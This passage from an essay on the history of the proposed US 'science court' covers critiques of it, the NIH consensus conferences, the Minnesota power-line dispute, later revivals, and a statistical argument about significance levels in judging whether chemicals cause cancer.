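Jasanoff chose the cases herself, and one case of each type cannot separate the effect of a procedure from other differences between the cases. Sulfites caused sudden reactions that doctors could report, whereas the Alar dispute was about cancers that nobody could trace to the chemical, so the sulfite panel may have had an easier job under any procedure. She also concedes that by the second ozone review the EPA had substantially improved its method of calculating risk. She concluded from the transcripts that the friendlier meetings mattered too, and she may be right, but nobody can say how much they mattered.

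A bigger difficulty is that neither of the EPA's failures looks much like a science court. In the first ozone review the agency was avoiding its critics, the opposite of what Kantrowitz wanted. In the Alar review a panel assessed the agency's work, and no case managers exchanged statements or questioned each other. Jasanoff concluded that the scientific assessment had taken over the policy-maker's role, which is close to an argument for Kantrowitz's rule. Judges who kept to that rule would have reported that the tests could not show how dangerous Alar was. The EPA would then have had to decide openly whether to leave a possible carcinogen on the market while it waited. The aspartame hearing, in which three scientist-judges heard evidence on a sweetener, came nearer to the 1976 design, and she thought it brought out the disagreements well but did little to guide policy.

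Jasanoff thought agencies needed independent scientists to certify that evidence met an acceptable standard, and she was wary of openly political committees. She objected to combining adversarial proceedings with a rigid separation of science and policy. The cases give agencies a decent reason to consult their scientific critics early and more than once, though she admits that repeated consultation costs too much for most programmes.

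She measured success by acceptance, asking whether the advisers backed the agency, whether anyone protested and whether the public believed the result. Acceptance matters to a government that has to enforce a rule, but it does not show that the rule rests on correct facts.

### When agreement is evidence

Sometimes agreement is good evidence. In the invented radiation case, the physicians' case manager accepted that no study had found extra cancers below 10 rems. An official could reasonably believe this, because she knew the literature and would have liked to deny it. But a number reached by bargaining may have no evidence behind it. She estimated sixty deaths and her opponent estimated zero. If they had settled on thirty just to end the negotiation, neither would have had any evidence for that number. The official would also have lost the most useful finding in the judges' report, that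 nobody knew the answer. Kantrowitz objected to this in particular, writing that burying ignorance in a political compromise hides the places where research is most needed.

Negotiation also helps a party that profits from delay. Ozawa (1991) reports in *Recasting Science* that the tobacco industry's research council gave 744 grants, worth $64 million, to 413 scientists between 1954 and 1980. One theory promoted against the link between smoking and lung cancer was that a genetic factor made people more likely both to smoke and to get the disease. Officials eventually found this less convincing than the theory that smoking causes cancer. If they had needed the industry's signature on an agreed statement, the industry could have refused to sign or insisted on a vaguer statement.

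Ozawa nevertheless supports consensus-based procedures. She thinks ordinary decision-making turns science into a weapon, and she quotes a court that faced a record of over 10,000 pages in a case about lead in petrol and remarked that somebody could find evidence for "virtually any inference one might care to draw." She acknowledges that changing the procedure redistributes bias, so groups used to winning under the old one may lose their advantage. Her comparison is a weak test, however, because it sets three real consensus procedures against hypothetical accounts of how conventional methods would have handled the same decisions.

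Field wrote in 2000 that "Facts are not negotiable, but presumptions are." A presumption is what everyone agrees to assume when the evidence runs out. The parties to the radiation dispute could not discover by bargaining whether tiny doses cause cancer, but they could bargain over whether the agency should assume that they do until somebody shows otherwise. Who bears the burden of proof is a policy question, and negotiation is a sensible way to settle it. Much of what the EPA discussed with its ozone advisers was of this kind, because what counts as an adverse effect is partly a matter of definition, which people can settle by agreement.

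### The consensus conferences at the National Institutes of Health

American medicine tried agreement by committee on a large scale. Perry (1988), in *Consensus Development*, writes that Congress became alarmed in 1976 about rising health costs, particularly expensive technologies already in use, such as coronary bypass surgery. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began holding consensus conferences. Jacoby writes that the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had conceived the programme with the science court as a model. By 1993 the NIH had sponsored more than 100 conferences, and other countries had copied the method.

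The National Academies' *Consensus Development at the NIH* describes the format as a mixture of trial, scientific meeting and town meeting. NIH staff and outside experts spent 12 to 15 months planning each conference, writing the questions and choosing the speakers. A panel of 10 to 15 researchers, doctors, statisticians and members of the public, none of whom was supposed to be an advocate on the topic, then heard a day and a half of presentations. The panel drafted its statement in private that afternoon and evening, read it to the audience on the third morning, took comments, and held a press conference.

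Jacoby blamed the programme's weaknesses on the parts of the science court that the NIH had left out. Speakers did not cross-examine each other. The NIH chose the topics, paid for the conference and received the results, whereas the task force had wanted money from a source with no stake. And the panel chairs, who had great influence, were sometimes doing research on the very treatment under review. Jacoby gives several examples of what followed:

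- The 1984 conference on lowering blood cholesterol and the 1985 one on chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery gave too little room to opponents, so the predictable recommendations carried less weight.
- The 1981 conference on CAT scanning came after hospitals had already adopted the machines.
- In 1992 a panel endorsed keyhole gall-bladder surgery as largely safe in the hands of a competent surgeon, but gave patients no advice on how to find one while the technique was new and spreading fast.

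The conference he praised was the 1983 one on liver transplants. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, needed to decide whether to pay for them. The panel had the evidence well in advance, and both sides had good speakers. Medicare agreed to pay soon afterwards.

Two years later, Jacoby's *Resolving Medical Controversies* (1995) argued more bluntly that consensus panels did not have to take a stand on difficult issues, so their conclusions were "often weak." Jasanoff's account leaves out this drawback. A group that has to agree by the next morning can do so most easily by saying less, and its audience cannot tell from the result whether the experts really agreed or avoided the difficult issues.

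But Jacoby had no working science court to compare with the NIH, so his belief that case managers and cross-examination would have fixed these faults is a reasonable guess. He supported Kantrowitz's way of testing evidence but rejected his limit on what a panel may discuss. He wanted the panels to consider cost, quality of life and ethics as well as safety and effectiveness, because patients and insurers care about them. His example was a 1984 conference on treating cancers of the limbs without amputation, where the panel refused to discuss how the alternatives affected patients' lives.

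The NIH retired the conference programme in 2013 without rebuilding it on the science court's principles. By then, several other organisations were already reviewing medical evidence.

### Mazur without judges, Field with arbitrators

Mazur gave up on the judges for a different reason. In the small university trials that he and Kantrowitz ran, opposing experts agreed on far more than anyone expected. In the power-line dispute, the two camps had fought for three years with almost no direct contact, and one side discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position. Some disagreements disappeared when someone reworded a claim to be less extreme or more specific. A few always remained, and Mazur found that existing knowledge could not resolve them, usually because the data did not exist.

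He concluded, in a finding he called surprising, that there is no point in having judges if they will only ever report that a question is "not answerable with the current state of knowledge." In his 1993 version, a referee would help the two sides list, in clear language, what they agreed on and what they did not, and policy-makers, journalists and the public would get both lists. He thought this would also satisfy the critics who feared an authoritarian court.

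It removes Commoner's objection, since nobody issues a ruling, and it avoids most of the trouble with bargaining, because the parties never have to settle the points they dispute. But Mazur's pattern might not hold outside a university. He was generalising from a handful of trials, and he had stopped the power-line exchange once the lists were clear, before any judge had looked at them. His experts also seem to have accepted corrections in good faith. A party like the tobacco industry could keep any claim on the disputed list for as long as it liked, and a reader could not tell a real gap in the evidence from a refusal to accept the evidence. Field similarly thinks a process without coercive power may suffer, because defenders of the status quo seldom bargain until they face a possible loss, and that a third party who can declare the facts inadequate may be critical.

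Even a panel that always answered "nobody knows" would therefore be of some use. The Alar and tobacco disputes were partly about whether the evidence was good enough to act on, and the companies were not the right people to decide that.

Field, an arbitrator and mediator, wanted to keep a deciding panel but change how it was formed. He wrote in 1995 that if he were designing the forum afresh, he would make it more like arbitration. Advocates with technical and legal training would work out the procedure, pick the panel members, and frame the factual questions so that scientists did not decide things outside their competence. The hearings would be public, and a regulator or a court could review the findings. He advised starting with small stakes and raising them once the designers had found the forum's faults.

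Letting the parties pick the panel answers Nelkin's doubt about finding neutral judges well, since neither side can easily complain about people it chose. Field did not think binding arbitration had much future in public disputes. Two companies may hand a patent dispute to a private panel because the patent is mostly their business, but nobody can sign away the public's interest in clean air. Choosing the panel raises the same difficulty. The power companies in the radiation case would know whom to send. The two million people living near the plants might be represented by the physicians, their local governments or an environmental group, which might want different arbitrators and different questions. Field called "Who represents 'the public'?" the biggest problem in any public dispute, and he did not claim to have solved it.

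## Why no science court was ever set up

Kantrowitz never got his full-scale test, although it looked likely for about a year. His task force had White House backing in early 1976. Daniel Greenberg mocked the plan in an article on 15 February, but even he began by admitting that it had "over a score of influential supporters in and out of government". Within two weeks the *New York Times* had picked up his nickname for the plan. Mazur blames the name for much of the plan's trouble but concedes that the talk it started also kept reporters interested.

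### The Leesburg colloquium

The interim report in *Science* announced a public meeting for the following month. It took place in Leesburg, Virginia, from 19 to 21 September 1976. The National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department and the American Association for the Advancement of Science sponsored it jointly. About 250 people came, including scientists, engineers, lawyers and reporters. Field, who was there, remembers an electric atmosphere and prominent officials promising to support experiments.

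The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the plan's most famous critic. Over lunch, Mazur watched her and Kantrowitz try to charm each other into agreement. Kantrowitz prevailed, and Mead endorsed a trial run of the court. This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because someone who expected the court to fail could still want to see it tried.

Accounts of the meeting differed. According to Jurs, Kantrowitz described a general endorsement with notable exceptions, and a writer for *BioScience* thought the opponents were clearly in the minority. *Nature*'s correspondent called the meeting a "mélange of speculation" at which "nothing was really decided". All three may have been right, since most of the audience could have favoured a trial without anyone deciding what it would be about.

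The Secretary of Commerce, the president's science adviser and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) all endorsed an experiment with the court. Before the November election, both candidates, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, supported the principle, and Carter spoke of the need for "objective evaluations of scientific evidence".

In January 1977 the *New York Times* reported another round of endorsements, probably from 28 people in senior positions. The headline was "28 Leaders Endorse Science Court Test", and Mazur, citing the article, credits the leaders of the major scientific societies. Jurs cites the same article but writes that 28 leading scientific organisations offered their support, among them the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society. If the endorsements came from individuals, they show that the scientific establishment was willing to see a test,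 but they are weak evidence of what ordinary members of those societies thought.

### Waiting for the National Science Foundation

By then Kantrowitz thought money was the only remaining obstacle. He expected the National Science Foundation to provide it, and *Business Week* reported in January 1977 that the foundation was preparing to accept bids. Carter took office the same month. Mazur recalls that the new White House had other priorities, though it was not hostile to the science court, and that plans for a grand experiment quickly faded.

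In 1979 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Improving the Scientific and Technical Information Available to the Environmental Protection Agency* that the task force had ended while Ford was still president. The task force had done nothing after publishing its interim report, so it never chose a subject for the experiment or settled who would pay.

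In about 1977 the foundation let people know that it would like to see proposals. Several public bodies sent them, including the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures. The foundation rejected them all because their designs would not give statistically significant results. That standard was very hard to meet, because a researcher would have to compare many hearings with similar disputes that officials had handled in the usual way, and there were few suitable disputes.

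The GAO did not think the EPA had enough major scientific disputes to justify a permanent court, but it wanted a test and urged the foundation to formally invite proposals. Foundation officials answered that the idea was promising and that only a trial would show how well it worked, but they declined to issue the invitation because it would imply that they expected proposals worth funding. Officials in Carter's White House science office were less receptive. They thought that the real disagreements were about how to interpret data, and that an adversary procedure would be a burden and no better than existing advisory panels.

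So the science court had no natural sponsor. The foundation evaluated it as research and found it too small to prove anything, and the White House did not want it as a reform of government.

### The Minnesota power line

While officials in Washington lost interest, a state governor tried to convene a science court himself. In 1973 two power cooperatives had announced plans for a power station beside a lignite mine near Underwood, North Dakota. Lignite is a low-grade coal that costs too much to haul long distances, so they planned to burn it there and send the electricity to Minnesota. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (1981) describes a 425-mile, 400-kilovolt direct-current line. About 170 of those miles were in Minnesota, where the line required 659 towers on land belonging to 476 owners.

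The towers were about 180 feet high, and some stood in the middle of cultivated fields. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 Physics Today news round-up that also covered the power line, federal agencies would not let the line follow interstate highways because they thought it would be unsightly there, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas. So the cooperatives proposed routes that cut diagonally across farms.

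Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who later became a US senator, described the planning of the power line to the broadcaster Studs Terkel in WFMT's *Paul Wellstone reads from and discusses his book "Powerline"* (1981). Consultants had scored the places the line might cross, with higher scores for places it should avoid. A highway got five points, an airport four, a sizeable town three, and farmland zero. The farmers could see that the zero was somebody's judgment of how much their land mattered, presented as part of a technical study.

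Local officials in Pope and Grant counties denied or deferred the permits in 1974. The cooperatives then asked the state to take over, and the state approved a corridor for the line in October 1975. It did not certify that Minnesota needed the line until April 1976, and it issued the construction permit that June. Farmers began to obstruct the surveyors. Wellstone describes farmers parking trucks in front of the surveyors' instruments, running saws so the crews could not hear one another, and driving manure spreaders upwind of the crews.

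Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976 and tried to settle the dispute in person. In March 1977 a mediator from the American Arbitration Association brought the two sides together, but they did not reach an agreement. That month Perpich publicly proposed a science court.

His staff had divided the dispute into three parts. They thought the courts should deal with compensation for the farmers, and the legislature with whether the cooperatives had followed the law in choosing the route. They wanted scientists to judge the third part, health and safety. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation indicated they would pay for this.

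### What each side wanted the court to decide

The cooperatives agreed with Governor Perpich that the court should consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it also to consider whether Minnesota needed the power line, whether it could go elsewhere, how it would affect farming, and whether the cooperatives should have the power to take private land in return for payment, known as eminent domain. They also wanted Perpich to be the judge instead of the scientists, which would have made him take responsibility for the answer.

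The science court was never held because the protesters also wanted construction to stop while it sat, and the cooperatives would not accept a moratorium. The Minnesota Supreme Court had ruled for the cooperatives on 30 September 1977, and construction began in the state on 1 November. On 15 December the protesters agreed to demand a science court, but five days later they decided not to support one unless building stopped during the hearing. Alice Tripp, a farmer who helped lead the protest, wrote in *Farmers Topple Towers* (1980) that the terms would have required the farmers to stop protesting during the hearing, while the cooperatives went on building and the court had no power to stop them.

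Both sides had reasonable positions. The crews put up the first tower in March 1978 and the last in September, so a six-month hearing might have reported only after the line was finished, and the farmers would meanwhile have given up the only thing that had slowed construction. The cooperatives had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars and had just won in the state's highest court. A pause would have cost them money with no promise that the protests would end afterwards.

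Ed Schrom, a state senator and farmer, was harsher. He told the Minnesota Historical Society in a February 1978 interview that even the protesters no longer believed in the health hazards, because if they did they would have accepted the court. He pointed to a similar power line in California, where families had farmed under the wires for eight years. His argument is weak, since a person can believe in a danger and still refuse a hearing that cannot prevent it.

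But health may not have been the farmers' main reason. Barry Casper, the physicist who had attacked the task force's plan in 1976, interviewed farmers with Wellstone. In the *Hastings Center Report* in 1978, they concluded that health got so much attention partly because official procedures such as environmental impact statements steered people towards it, and partly because uncertain dangers are useful for organising a protest. The farmers minded losing their land without their consent for a need they did not believe in. They saw the proposed court as a forum for "only quite peripheral technical issues". Ronnie Brooks, the governor's assistant, however, said that health and safety were by far the main issues people had raised.

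Both accounts may be accurate. Brooks relied on legislative hearings, where a farmer who said the towers were ugly would get less notice than one who asked about electric shocks, while Casper and Wellstone spoke to people at home. But Casper was not a neutral observer. He was so moved by the farmers' case that he ran for lieutenant governor in 1978, with Tripp as the candidate for governor, and they took 20 per cent of the vote in the Democratic primary against Perpich.

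Perpich rejected the farmers' proposals in the spring of 1978, and the court never met. He had already authorised up to 175 state troopers to control the protests. The line began commercial service on 1 August 1979. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, vandals toppled sixteen towers between 1978 and 1983 and shot out at least 9,500 insulators.

### Whether the dispute was a fair test

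Critics of the science court treated Minnesota as proof that it could not work. Kantrowitz answered that nobody had tried it there. He thought the broader forum that Casper and Wellstone wanted was possible, provided that a science court handled only the scientific facts and left values and "competing life styles" to others.

Robert Banks, who wrote the Minnesota health department's study of the line, reviewed the episode in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (1980). He concluded that the court would be useful for narrow regulatory questions that scientists were still arguing among themselves, but not for resolving a conflict once it had reached the public. This fits Minnesota well, but a single failed negotiation is weak support for so broad a rule. The rule would also exclude nuclear power and the supersonic transport, the sort of disputes that had made people want a science court.

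The timing may have mattered more than the publicity. The task force had wanted to start from a decision the government still had to make, but Minnesota had issued the construction permit nine months before Perpich made his offer. A finding on health could have changed that decision only if somebody was willing to reopen it, as the farmers' moratorium would have required.

A science court would probably not have given the farmers a clear answer anyway. Banks's study appeared in November 1977, a week after building began, and according to Tripp it concluded that too little was known about the hazards to stop construction. Her side thought the same lack of knowledge was a reason not to build. By 1981, Wellstone told Terkel, farmers living near the working line were complaining of dizziness and numbness. They wanted the line shut down until it was shown to be safe, while the companies wanted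 to keep running it unless someone showed it was unsafe. Judges in a science court could have reported how little was known, but the state would still have had to decide which side bore the burden of proof.

### Breast X-rays and fusion reactors

Kantrowitz pointed to two cases where he thought the idea had already done some good. In one, John Bailar, the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, proposed a science court in early 1977 on whether doctors should routinely X-ray women for breast cancer. The hearing never took place, but the professional societies agreed on guidelines. Bailar told *Physics Today* that "the very possibility of a science-court procedure" had been enough to make them do so. Kantrowitz added that the societies had changed their official advice on women under 50.

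This claim may be true, since people who expect an opponent to question them in public have a good reason to settle their weaker points first. But the evidence for it comes from the man who made the threat. The societies had other reasons to act that year, when the National Institutes of Health devoted its first consensus conference to breast cancer screening, and nobody seems to have asked them why they acted.

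The other case did involve a hearing. In the spring of 1977 the federal energy agency that soon became the Department of Energy had to compare eleven unusual designs for fusion reactors, such as the Elmo Bumpy Torus, and choose the most promising for further work. Its officials thought ordinary peer review would take too long, so they appointed advocates, who had usually helped to develop the design they defended, and critics, who looked for important flaws. A panel of physicists, reactor specialists and a representative of the electricity industry scored each design on its physics, the technology it needed and how desirable the reactor would be.

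James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased. He said the participants behaved much more like scientists than lawyers, and that some critics changed their minds when an advocate produced convincing evidence. He also said some critics had not understood their role or had not taken it seriously enough.

The fusion review shows that scientists will argue in front of a panel without courtroom theatrics, but it is weak evidence for a science court in a public dispute. Scoring a reactor's desirability is a value judgement, which the task force's rules would have kept from the panel. The people who wanted money for their designs could also hardly refuse to take part. Kantrowitz thought this was crucial. He said the department had enough power to impose the procedure, while the governor of Minnesota did not.

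### Three explanations of the failure

Kantrowitz blamed the politicians, writing in 1993 that it had not been hard to get promises from presidential campaigns, but that elected officials lost interest in a body intended to limit their freedom to present the facts as they wished. He wrote that both sides of what he called the politics-science complex in Washington paid lip service to new procedures, but neither would help create "an institution that might not be easy to control".

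The promises came before the election and nothing came after it, which fits this explanation, but the same could have happened if Carter's staff had been busy with other things. Perpich is also an awkward example for Kantrowitz, because he was an elected official who asked for a science court. A finding by scientists would have spared him part of a bitter decision, and he turned down the farmers' suggestion that he be the judge. Politicians may welcome an independent ruling when they would rather not decide, and avoid one when they already know what they want to do.

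Mazur blamed bad luck and bad publicity, including the change of president and the unfortunate name. He also thought that the politics of technology had become calmer. In the 1970s the challenges came from maverick scientists and angry residents, and a new institution seemed necessary to impose order. By 1993 the protesters had become professional lobbying organisations with offices in Washington. Mazur did not think that technical disputes were resolved any better than before, only that they looked more orderly, so fewer people wanted a radical remedy. This helps to explain why nobody revived the plan in the 1980s, but not why it collapsed in the first months of 1977. The name does not explain the collapse either, because the nickname was almost a year old when the 28 leaders gave their support.

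The critics thought the idea failed because it was a bad one. A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore, which Field quotes, said the science court "withered on the vine" largely because it is doubtful that anyone can separate scientific issues from policy. Carter's science office had made a similar objection in 1979, that the real disputes were about interpretation, so the criticism carried some weight with officials at the time. But the Gore report was written sixteen years after the project died. The critics had also published their main arguments before the endorsements of January 1977, and they won no new argument in the weeks when the project died.

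Of these explanations, the change of president accounts best for the timing. The idea had one promoter and a temporary committee, but no law, no budget and no agency that needed it. When the administration that had made the promises left office, no remaining official had a duty to keep them.

### Who refuses a hearing

Mazur also noticed that in all the small hearings he and Kantrowitz organised, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side needed prodding. The winning side saw that a hearing could not improve its position and might damage it. This reluctance would have been a problem for a science court even under a friendly president.

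He had first encountered this in New York State, in the power-line exercise at Syracuse. The scientists who thought the lines were safe helped him improve the list of disputed claims, then refused to debate it. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, quote their reasons. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". One feared that a hearing would give their opponent's arguments undeserved credibility, and another feared that an untried court might "go wrong". Another warned that a ruling contradicting bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences could affect the nation's whole system for moving electricity.

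Some of these are respectable reasons. A scientist who thinks a claim is worthless may refuse to debate it because a public debate can do harm by making the claim look like one side of an open question. But a scientist who was afraid of losing could give the same reasons, and an outsider cannot easily tell the difference. Two of the three authors, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, were the opponents in question, so they had an interest in how the refusal looked.

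The Minnesota case does not fit this pattern neatly. The cooperatives were winning, and they were willing to have a hearing as long as it was narrow and did not delay construction, since such a hearing could do them little harm. The farmers, who were losing, demanded a hearing and then refused the one they were offered. Each side wanted a science court on terms that protected its position.

A voluntary science court cannot make either side take part, and the 1976 task force had no answer to this problem. If one side stays away, the organisers can appoint somebody else to argue its case, but that side will say the substitute argued it badly. An agency can compel people only when they depend on it, as the fusion researchers did. Otherwise the court needs a legal power to summon the parties.

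### Later revivals

Ordinary courts have that power, and several lawyers tried to put scientific judges on them. In 1981, William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg proposed that federal courts use juries of college graduates, or panels of expert judges, in complicated cases. Later that decade, Troyen Brennan suggested a special panel for lawsuits over hazardous substances. Neither plan was adopted.

The fullest proposal of this kind was Jurs's 2010 plan for a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges have had to decide for themselves whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the evidence. Before that, many only had to ask whether other scientists in the field generally accepted the methods. Jurs cited studies suggesting that judges may lack the skills to do this. His court would have judges with scientific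 training, and it would take cases whose evidence was complex or new and likely to come up again elsewhere. He argued that specialised courts for bankruptcy and patents had already worked well.

Jurs's court, unlike Kantrowitz's, would have decided private lawsuits, so its judgments would have bound the parties and a defendant who was winning could not have refused to take part. Jurs also wanted less adversarial argument. He thought the contest between hired experts distorted science in court, whereas Kantrowitz had relied on cross-examination to expose the distortions. Congress has not created the court.

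The next attempt to revive the idea had opposing sides but no judges. In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former official in Obama's Energy Department, called for a "red team" review of climate science, in which a red team attacks a finding to expose its weak points and a "blue team" defends it. Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA under President Trump, took up the idea and talked of televising the debate. He was a poor choice to organise it because he had already said publicly that he did not think carbon dioxide was a primary contributor to global warming. Many climate scientists objected, much as the power-line experts in New York had, that a staged debate would give weak claims equal standing with strong ones. John Kelly, the White House chief of staff, stopped the plan before either team met, and Pruitt resigned in 2018.

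In 2025 Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, departed further from Kantrowitz's design. He chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream assessments of climate change, including Koonin, and they worked in private as the Climate Working Group. They published their report in July, on the day the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the agency cited their work. The same five people argued one side and wrote the conclusions, an arrangement Kantrowitz had set out to abolish in 1967.

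More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. Wright dissolved the five researchers' group in September 2025, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in setting it up. The following month, the EPA withdrew the 2009 finding, saying the Clean Air Act did not authorize it to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It therefore did not have to decide whether the researchers or their critics were right.

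## Can scientific facts be judged apart from values?

The objection that nobody can separate scientific facts from policy outlasted the science court, and the Gore report repeated it in 1993. It also applies to the EPA's cancer guidelines. Howard Latin notes in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* that the guidelines make the same division as Kantrowitz, treating the estimate of a risk as science and the decision whether to tolerate it as politics.

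Critics who objected that facts cannot be judged apart from values meant at least three different things. Barry Casper and the physicist Earl Callen argued that values decide which questions a court would ask. The philosopher Carl Cranor argued that values decide how much evidence is enough to answer them. Sheila Jasanoff argued that values affect the findings themselves, through the way experts interpret their data. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and some weaken the case for a science court much more than others.

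### Which questions to ask

Callen wrote to *Science* shortly before the Leesburg meeting. According to Jurs, Callen doubted that the court could complete even its first step, because it is not so easy to separate facts from everything else in a dispute. Casper asked whether the "choice of the significant questions" was independent of political and value judgements, and answered, "In general it is not." He added that separating the facts would be a mistake even if it were possible, because an issue becomes important only when people add considerations beyond the facts.

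Casper was right about this, but the point does little to weaken the case for the court. If a question is poorly chosen, officials get a true answer they do not need, as in the invented radiation case. The remedy is to let more people help choose the questions.

Kantrowitz could accept all of this. He quoted David Hume and Karl Popper, who both held that nobody can deduce what ought to be done from a statement of fact alone, and he agreed that a decision always needs a value judgement as well. That answers people who think the facts can settle a policy, but not Cranor, who thought scientists were already making value judgements when they decided whether something counted as a fact.

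### How much evidence is enough

Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, used chemicals that may cause cancer as his test case. Research scientists guard mainly against false positives, because a false discovery can mislead everyone who builds on it, while a real effect they miss will probably turn up later. A public health agency has reason to worry more about false negatives, because people may fall ill while it waits.

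The usual guard against false positives is a significance test. Suppose that the workers at a factory would ordinarily have 10 cancers over some period, and that they have 15 after using a new chemical. A statistician asks how often chance alone would produce 15 or more if the chemical did nothing. The Poisson formula, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the answer:

P(15 or more, when the average is 10) = 1 − (sum of e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k! for k from 0 to 14) ≈ 0.083

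By convention, scientists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This study of cancer among workers is therefore negative at the 5 per cent level, but the same cases give a positive result at the 10 per cent level.

The 5 per cent test also fails to catch a good many dangerous chemicals. To pass it, the factory would need at least 16 cancers. If the chemical really raises the cancer rate by half, the average would be 15, and there would be 16 or more only 43 per cent of the time. The test would miss a true 50 per cent increase more often than it found one. Lowering the number of cancers required reduces these misses, but produces more false alarms:

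| Cancers needed for a positive result | Chance of condemning a harmless chemical | Chance of missing a true 50% increase |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the 5% level) | 5% | 57% |
| 15 (the 10% level) | 8% | 47% |
| 12 | 30% | 18% |
| 9 | 67% | 4% |

With this many workers, no row keeps both errors low. In a factory with ten times as many, the comparison would be between 100 cancers and 150, and a 5 per cent test would miss the increase less than once in a hundred times. But a factory that large may not exist, and waiting for more cancers to occur is also a policy choice.

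Cranor (1997), in *The Normative Nature of Risk Assessment*, proposed choosing among imperfect tests by picking the procedure with the lowest total cost. The total is the number of false negatives times the social cost of each, plus the number of false positives times the social cost of each, plus the cost of the testing.

Suppose an agency runs the factory study on 100 chemicals, of which 50 are harmless and 50 raise the cancer rate by half. If it requires 16 cancers to condemn a chemical, it will on average condemn 2.4 harmless chemicals and miss 28.4 harmful ones. If it requires 15, the figures are 4.2 and 23.3. Requiring 15 is better unless condemning a harmless chemical is about three times as bad as missing a harmful one. But if only 10 of the 100 chemicals are harmful, requiring 15 catches one more harmful chemical on average and condemns about three more harmless ones, so it is better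 only if missing a harmful chemical is about three times as bad as condemning a harmless one.

The best cut-off therefore depends partly on how many chemicals are harmful, which toxicologists can try to estimate. It also depends on how bad each mistake is, and toxicologists have no special authority to judge that. A panel that applied the 5 per cent rule out of habit would be making that judgement without noticing.

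Cranor's comparison with the law is looser. He thought the 5 per cent level was roughly equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a p-value is not the probability that a chemical is harmless. Fifteen cancers are about three times as likely if the chemical raises the cancer rate by half as they are if it has no effect. An official who had given the chemical a 50 per cent chance of being harmful should now put that chance at about 75 per cent, which would satisfy a civil court, but one who had started at 10 per cent should now put it at only about 25 per cent, which would not. So no significance level corresponds to a legal standard of proof. The example still supports his main complaint, because evidence can be good enough to win a lawsuit and fail the scientists' usual test.

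Kantrowitz wanted judges to state without hesitation when the evidence for a view was inadequate. Cranor replied that whether evidence is adequate depends on what it is needed for. A court might truthfully report that scientists cannot conclude that a chemical causes cancer in humans, and the public might then assume that the chemical is safe. Many American laws allow a chemical to stay on sale until an agency shows that it is dangerous, so a demanding standard of evidence usually helps the manufacturer.

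Cross-examination might not expose the problem. It works well when one side has hidden something, but if both case managers learned the 5 per cent rule as students, neither would think to question it.

### The exercise at Syracuse

Mazur was puzzled in 1993 that people still raised the separability objection. He called it a "red herring" and thought it came from people who deny that science is more objective than other ways of knowing. This explanation is unfair to Cranor, who rejected that view in his article. But Mazur also had evidence from the power-line exercise he had run in the 1970s.

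Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at the Veterans Administration hospital in Syracuse, had testified that the electric and magnetic fields around high-voltage lines might be dangerous. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who had argued that the fields were harmless. He explained that he was nonpartisan, enclosed an article on the science court, and asked for help in listing the facts in dispute. Only Becker and Marino drew up a list. It made three claims:

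- Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
- The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to cause them.
- Nobody can show that any of these likely effects is harmless.

The other experts objected that almost anything could be a "biological effect" and that "likely" had no clear meaning. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that the fields could never affect anybody in any way. Mazur and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary opponent of apple juice, who claims that drinking five gallons a year harms people. The judges could not reject this claim without evidence on every known disease.

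Becker and Marino had started with what was possible because they believed one of their opponents thought such effects impossible. The opponent told Mazur that he did not think this, which settled the point.

The revised list was far more specific. According to it, people who lived for as little as five years with the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a stated design would be more likely to differ from other people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. The list gave examples of what to measure, such as blood pressure and reaction time.

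One opponent still found it "almost impossible to judge". He wanted the field strength and a complete list of measurements, since otherwise Becker and Marino could always propose another measurement when the first few showed nothing. Two others now found the claims clear enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not reply. The pro-line side had suggested further refinements, but Mazur stopped there because he thought he had shown that a referee could isolate the factual issues.

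The exercise shows that a referee with no power over hostile experts can get them to replace a vague accusation with testable claims. Casper and Callen had given little reason to expect this. But the exercise involved only one dispute and six experts.

The third of the original claims was a value judgment about the burden of proof, since it implied that the power companies had to show that the lines were safe. Mazur's procedure rightly dropped it from the revised list of factual claims, but the disagreement over that burden remained.

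The revised list also left out how strong the evidence had to be. Mazur and colleagues suggested that a comparison using "conventional levels" of significance would settle the claims, and noted that stating the level would improve the list. The omission mattered more than they suggested. If a researcher tested each of the 18 listed measurements at the 5 per cent level, and the measurements were independent, there would be a 60 per cent chance of at least one significant difference even if the line were harmless. A stricter level would reduce that risk but miss more real effects. Both sides could therefore have accepted the list and still reached opposite conclusions from the same study.

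Mazur answered objections of this kind by granting that all human discourse involves some evaluation, and said that he wanted to remove only blatant policy preferences. Values could stay if all the contending groups shared them or if they were "too subtle to affect practical decisions". The 5 per cent convention shows the weakness of this rule, because scientists on both sides may share it and it can still determine whether a chemical stays on sale.

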